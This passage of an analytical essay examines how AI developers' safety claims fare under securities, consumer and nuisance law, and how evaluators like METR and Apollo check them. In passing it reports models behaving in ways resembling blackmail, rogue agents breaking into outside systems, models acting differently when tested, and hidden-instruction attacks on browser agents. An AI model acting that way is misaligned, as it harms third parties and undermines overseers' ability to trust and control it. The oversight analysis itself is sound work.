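Mowshowitz thinks it does, "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

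Mills concludes nearly the opposite, calling the filing "an unusually candid warning". Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Anthropic is specific with investors about what has already happened, such as the four break-ins and the models, including its own, that have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It is vaguer with them about the worst that might happen than Amodei's essay, which gives a mechanism, a time range and an estimate of the damage. Securities law probably explains some of this difference, since a company that leaves out a known incident may face a lawsuit, while a precise forecast of disaster gives investors another statement to challenge if it turns out wrong.

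Chakravorti, a business professor who keeps a register of harms from AI, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can result. This breaks no rules, because a prospectus exists to protect investors. But it isn't a good general account of AI's dangers, because a harm that falls entirely on outsiders has no obvious place in it. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, should publish a separate statement of the risks to everyone else.

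The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic because it set the company apart from competitors, but that the company is legally liable for what it says in its prospectus. The argument is right about the models' break-ins, which could worry customers, but less convincing about human extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the value of everything. Anthropic's shares then lose 10% of their expected value, but so does every other investment, so an investor has no reason to sell one and buy another. A 10% chance that the government bans Anthropic's products, however, lowers the value of its shares alone. The company therefore risks little by telling investors about extinction, compared with telling them about political threats to its business.

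Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the drafting problem in September, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". The warnings didn't put investors off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes public anxiety about AI and fears of a bubble at the time. This strong demand suggests that investors either expected the warnings or gave them little weight.

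Some critics also see the public warnings as part of the sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve such a lead. Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself even if Amodei is sincere.

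### Deception about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Its inquiry of September 2026 is at an earlier stage than the state lawsuits that followed, and Anthropic lists an FTC inquiry among its disputes with Washington, according to Stanciuc. During an investigation, the FTC can subpoena internal documents and compare them with what the company published, without having to accuse it of breaking the law or say which statements it doubts. An engineer's email, for example, may make a published safety claim look much less careful.

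On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI broke state consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Seven of the states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) have Republican attorneys general, and the eighth, Arizona, does not, as *Platformer* reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

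Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of leading people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety for profit. The Arizona Attorney General's Office alleges deception in the headline of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states say the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. They also cite OpenAI's rogue agents. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", language that resembles the AI companies' own warnings.

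The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show they are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, it would be using a law about honest advertising to limit AI research.

OpenAI responded to the deception suit by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. The first statement is a new claim about product quality that the company's opponents can check. According to Fortune, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had said a week earlier that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended.

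The cases are still only allegations, and many of the incidents may predate the teen version of ChatGPT, which came out in August. But similar suits have succeeded. The same month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state over young people's use of social media.

Consumer law treats vague boasts more leniently than specific factual claims. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", meaning praise so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model, and it could try to defend that phrase as puffery. It couldn't use that defence for the statement that Astra never attacked an unauthorised target in a particular test, because anyone with the records can check it. The specific statement is far more useful to customers but creates more legal risk.

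### California's claim of a public nuisance

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags" in a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

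The deception claim again concerns what OpenAI said. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, such as the right to safety, and the state can try to prove one even if everything OpenAI said was true. What the company knew can matter a great deal. In 2017, a California appeals court held lead paint manufacturers liable for a nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

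Frank warnings can therefore help a developer in one part of a lawsuit and hurt it in another. If a developer warned that its agents might break into other companies' systems, it can say that it never hid the risk, but the state can reply that it knew the risk and went ahead. A developer that only reassured the public can more easily deny knowing about the danger but is more exposed to a charge of deception.

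The case is as recent as the other states' suits. In October, OpenAI responded to the allegations about rogue agents by saying it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. That response may help with later incidents, but it doesn't address whether the company should have prevented the one in July.

### When usage limits count against the seller

A developer can lose a customer over a safety feature even when nobody disputes how the developer described it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced he had told every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national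 security.

By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Using several providers is a sensible aim for any military, and it doesn't require calling the old supplier a security risk.

In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Both rulings could stand because the courts were considering parallel designations under different laws, as the law firm Herbert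 Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is awkward for any developer that advertises control over its models as a safety feature. Anthropic tells the public that it can add classifiers, block requests and watch for misuse. A general may take this to mean that a private company could change or restrict a system during a war. That worry has some basis, since Anthropic planned in June to weaken Fable 5's answers to some AI researchers without telling them, though it dropped the secrecy within days. But the First Amendment ruling also matters, because developers would have good reason to keep quiet about safety if the government could punish them for their opinions.

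Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by quietly giving the Pentagon different terms from the ones it defended in public. Economists call an action a costly signal when it is credible because someone insincere would find it too expensive. Losing federal customers is better evidence that Anthropic means its usage limits than anything in the prospectus, although the publicity may have won it some customers elsewhere. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

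### One claim and its readers

Suppose a developer writes in a launch post that hidden instructions almost never mislead its browser agent. These are some of the people who may act on that sentence:

| Audience | How it may use the claim | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Business buyer | Connects the agent to confidential email | A contract dispute after a successful attack |
| Consumer, or a state attorney general | Takes it as a promise about the ordinary product | A deception suit if only the strongest safeguards achieved the result |
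| Investor | Expects more sales to cautious companies | A securities suit if the developer hid known failures |
| AI regulator | Compares it with confidential test records | An inquiry if the two don't match |
| Military customer | Asks who controls the safeguards | Exclusion as an unreliable supplier |

The phrase "almost never" causes much of the trouble because readers can't tell which test or which version of the product the developer means. Anthropic could instead give the results of its browsing test of Opus 5 in one sentence, with the number of attempts and the success rates with and without the outer safeguards. It could use that sentence for every audience in the table. The developer could keep one internal record of such results, with the date and test conditions, and base every document on it. The military customer would still ask who controls the safeguards, because test scores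 don't show that.

### Does liability make statements truer or scarcer?

It can do both. Suppose a developer gains $g$ from making a claim and thinks the probability that it is true is $t$. If the claim is false, the developer expects to pay a penalty $L$. If the law also requires disclosure, leaving out a true claim costs it $M$. The developer makes the claim when

$$g - (1-t)L > -tM, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t > \frac{L-g}{L+M}.$$

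Let $g$ be 1, and suppose the developer could make 100 claims, with its confidence in them spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Penalty for a false claim | Penalty for omitting a true one | Claims made | Share that are true | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 88% | 28 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 41 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 75% | 13 |

Penalizing only false claims makes the remaining claims more reliable, but the public also stops hearing many true ones. Also penalizing omissions brings back some of those true claims, along with some false ones. Launch posts are closer to the second and third rows, because developers can usually leave a subject out. A prospectus is closer to the last row, which helps explain why Anthropic's is so long.

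In this calculation, a company has less to gain from a warning than from good news. If plaintiffs can use a true warning as proof that the company knew about a danger, issuing it may cost the company 1 instead of earning it 1. If there is no penalty for omissions, the company then never warns, however sure it is. With an omission penalty of 2 and the same penalty of 4 for false claims, it warns only when it is more than 83% sure. Penalties for misleading the public may therefore reduce both boasting and warning, unless the law also requires companies to report hazards.

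The calculation leaves out a third option, writing something too vague to be false. A company that says AI "could" cause a catastrophe meets its duty to mention the subject without committing to a probability. If Mowshowitz is right about the passage on existential risk, Anthropic did this for the most serious danger in the filing.

Companies don't always become less forthcoming, however. Webull, an investment platform, reported that before the share sale Anthropic published a report raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one because it was less certain. Amodei published his second essay after Anthropic went public, when shareholders as well as governments could hold his words against the company. He may be freer to do this than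 most chief executives, because he and his co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

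## Checking a developer's safety claims from outside

Regulators, buyers and investors can't observe whether a developer means what it says about safety, but they can often estimate what it gave up to say it. Any company can publish a reassuring blog post, so an action that required a large sacrifice is better evidence, provided that a careless company would not have made the same sacrifice.

Take a developer that could win $20 million in extra contracts by looking safe. It offers to open its training records to outside testers, which takes $5 million of staff time. If it has been careful, that is the whole cost. If it has been careless, it will also lose $30 million in business if the public learns what the testers found. Let $p$ be the chance that the public does learn. Only careful developers make the offer if

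$$5 < 20 < 5 + 30p, \qquad \text{so } p > 0.5.$$

If a careless developer can keep bad findings unpublished more than half the time, it will invite outside testers just as a careful developer would, and a buyer can't use the invitation to tell them apart. Before giving a company credit for inviting testers, a buyer should find out what the testers may publish.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

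*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. It sorts costly signals by when the sender pays and whether the sender can earn the money back. The examples in the table are more recent than the paper.

| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | Example from 2026 | Weakness |
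|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | OpenAI's published framework, which California law obliges it to follow | A vague promise is hard to break |
| Sunk costs | At once, for good | OpenAI's two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in | Outsiders can't put a price on the lost time |
| Installment costs | A little at a time, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5, which use computing power and annoy some customers | It can stop paying |
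| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn the money back | Training a browser agent to ignore hidden instructions | It might have paid anyway, for profit |

California's fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so a published safety framework constrains the company mainly through the threat of embarrassment and lost customers.

Reducible costs, meaning costs a developer can recover over time, are the weakest evidence of sincerity. A developer that presents a safety feature as product quality is telling buyers that the feature pays for itself. That may be a good reason to buy the product, but it is weak evidence of what the developer would do if safety cost it money.

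### Two release decisions and a boardroom dispute

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card that described the dangers of GPT-4 in detail, and they counted it as a real signal of concern for safety. But they thought ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed the card by pushing other companies to rush out their own products.

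Anthropic trained the first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it until March 2023. The researchers saw this delay as a costly signal of restraint. They classed it as an installment cost because Anthropic fell further behind commercially the longer it waited.

Anthropic's delay in releasing the model was weaker evidence at the time than it seems in hindsight. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that holds back a finished model from one whose model isn't ready, or one that can't afford the computing to serve it. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly only days before the launch. Until then, regulators couldn't have used the delay as a signal, even if it was sincere.

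Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. According to press reports, Sam Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised its rival. He told colleagues that such criticism from a director was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, and senior figures at OpenAI discussed removing her from the board. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner gave up her seat.

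The dispute over the paper was one of several, and nobody has shown that it caused the dismissal. But Altman's reported objection suggests he expected regulators to take such comparisons seriously.

### Plenty of responsibility, little accountability

Costly signals are rare, and outsiders mostly have to rely on text. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", collected the top 25 results per company and reviewed them for relevance. The collection, complete by July 2025, contains 38 updates such as policy announcements, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages.

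They used critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power. Two of the researchers separately coded sample documents, compared their results and agreed on a list of themes. One of them then applied the list to the whole collection. The researchers looked at what the companies discuss as safety, how the companies phrase it and what they leave out.

De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely, among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave accountability unclear. They use "accountability" to mean the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has caused. Google, for example, promises to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without making clear who would face consequences. In another document, it advises governments to be cautious about changing the law on liability for AI.

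The companies also like to draw comparisons with dangerous industries. Anthropic likens its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The comparison is reasonable for testing, but in those industries an outside authority can shut down the power station or ground the aircraft. A regulator who reads such a passage should ask which outside authority, if any, could take the model out of use.

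Buyers can use the distinction when reading a contract for a browser agent. A promise of "shared responsibility for security" is much less useful to them than a clause specifying who pays if the agent forwards confidential email.

Discourse analysis examines how companies describe safety, so it can't show how safe their models are. A developer with evasive documents may have excellent safeguards. The study also provides little evidence about sales claims, because the researchers excluded marketing and dropped Microsoft from the sample after finding that most of its documents were written for other businesses. The documents they analyzed predate California's SB 53, which made developers more accountable for following their own frameworks.

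### What scorecards measure

A buyer without time to read 75 documents may use a public scorecard instead. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

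Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead counts how many of 100 kinds of information a developer discloses. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited developers to submit the information. Scoring developers can evidently lead them to publish more, but their models may not have become safer.

Overall grades also depend on how the graders weight the parts. If developer A scores 90 for disclosure and 50 for safeguards, and developer B scores 60 and 75, then A wins 70 to 67.5 when both parts count equally, but B wins 70 to 63.3 when safeguards count double. A bank that plans to give an agent access to its email should ignore both totals and look for the result on hidden instructions, if there is one.

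Scorecards help readers notice when a company has no published policy or has stopped reporting something. They are bad at catching false statements, because the graders mostly read what the companies wrote. They also can't cover a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Where a scorecard includes test results, the reader also has to check that the tests don't just reward a more capable model.

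### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see some of what the documents leave out. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can do damage inside a company long before launch, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its argument holds whoever does them.

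In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord's promise is much weaker than the pledges of ongoing access, since a company could arguably keep it with a short audit of one small topic.

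The agreements that followed give evaluators very different powers:

| Evaluator and host | Access and scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools, assessing risk | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine controls and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential details, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
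| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes |

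Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

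The loss of the veto matters even if Anthropic never used it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that included a veto. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. But when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows, so even many favourable reviews are weak evidence.

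OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. It may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses that the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on every request for further access. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and it will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the July break-in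 happened during internal testing.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of that pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which he finds plausible, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company that measures itself against the weaker of two promises can report success without having met the stronger one. OpenAI may still meet Altman's pledge, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

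Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. If so, its cost could be reduced, because OpenAI gets help debugging its models.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for the pilot. Anthropic does pay Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

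Outside evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the developers they check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would have to decline the audit, and that METR has too few people for the job.

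The most serious part of Gyges's criticism is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Only a law could fix this weakness. Without one, the main protection is that expelling an evaluator would be public and embarrassing. That may be enough in ordinary times, but perhaps not when the evaluator has found something that threatens the company.

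Access alone doesn't make a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Outsiders can't yet judge the work at OpenAI by these standards, because Transluce's access begins only in early December and Apollo's team has until about March. METR's work at Anthropic has already produced results that make it possible to check one of the company's claims.

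### Checking "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to the report's public version as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

A reader first needs to know what Anthropic measured, because research has no natural unit of speed and different measures give very different answers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But research may not speed up by the same amount, because experiments may still yield nothing or have to wait for computing power.

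In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. Most of the team concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The main analysis, which combined many benchmarks into one index, gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

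The doubling METR reported doesn't by itself refute Anthropic's sentence, which was only about AI's contribution. METR put AI's share of the acceleration in October at roughly 80%. If the pace rose by 100% and AI accounted for about 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The 80% is a subjective estimate, so this calculation shows that Anthropic's sentence could be literally true, but not that it was.

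Anyone checking a claim about faster progress should examine the baseline as closely as the measure. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that time, the later increase looks bigger than it is. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This replaces the 19-month period with a single date and omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so a regulator should ask whether the same models would have crossed the old threshold.

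Hardly anyone could verify the claim. METR's team had 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw the private version of the risk report and scores for unreleased models. It neither requested nor received permission to use those models itself. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason is believable, because a rival would want details of how a company speeds up its research.

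The redactions removed evidence but left the main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the earlier example, an invitation to testers is informative because the public might hear bad news. Here the public did hear it, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

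The sentence itself was easy for Anthropic to write. Giving the private report to people who could contradict the public one was riskier. Anthropic had reason to expect criticism because METR (2026) had found in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Anthropic's willingness to let METR look again is better evidence of good faith than anything in the August wording.

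That wording left out Anthropic's doubts. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. At that speed, a year's worth of progress takes 185 days, compared with 183 days at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

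Anthropic gave other audiences a less reassuring account. In September, Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called for a slowdown. In October, the company told investors that it would lose to rivals without this kind of automation. None of these statements contradicts the public August report outright, since each concerns a slightly different question. But someone who read only that report would have thought Anthropic was more confident, and further from a doubling, than it was.

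A regulator should treat the claim as roughly 2, with wide uncertainty, and ask for the private report. An investor should not assume that faster progress on benchmarks means equally fast growth in sales. The figure hardly matters to a company choosing a browser agent, which would do better to ask Anthropic for results from hidden-instruction tests run with the safeguards the company will use.
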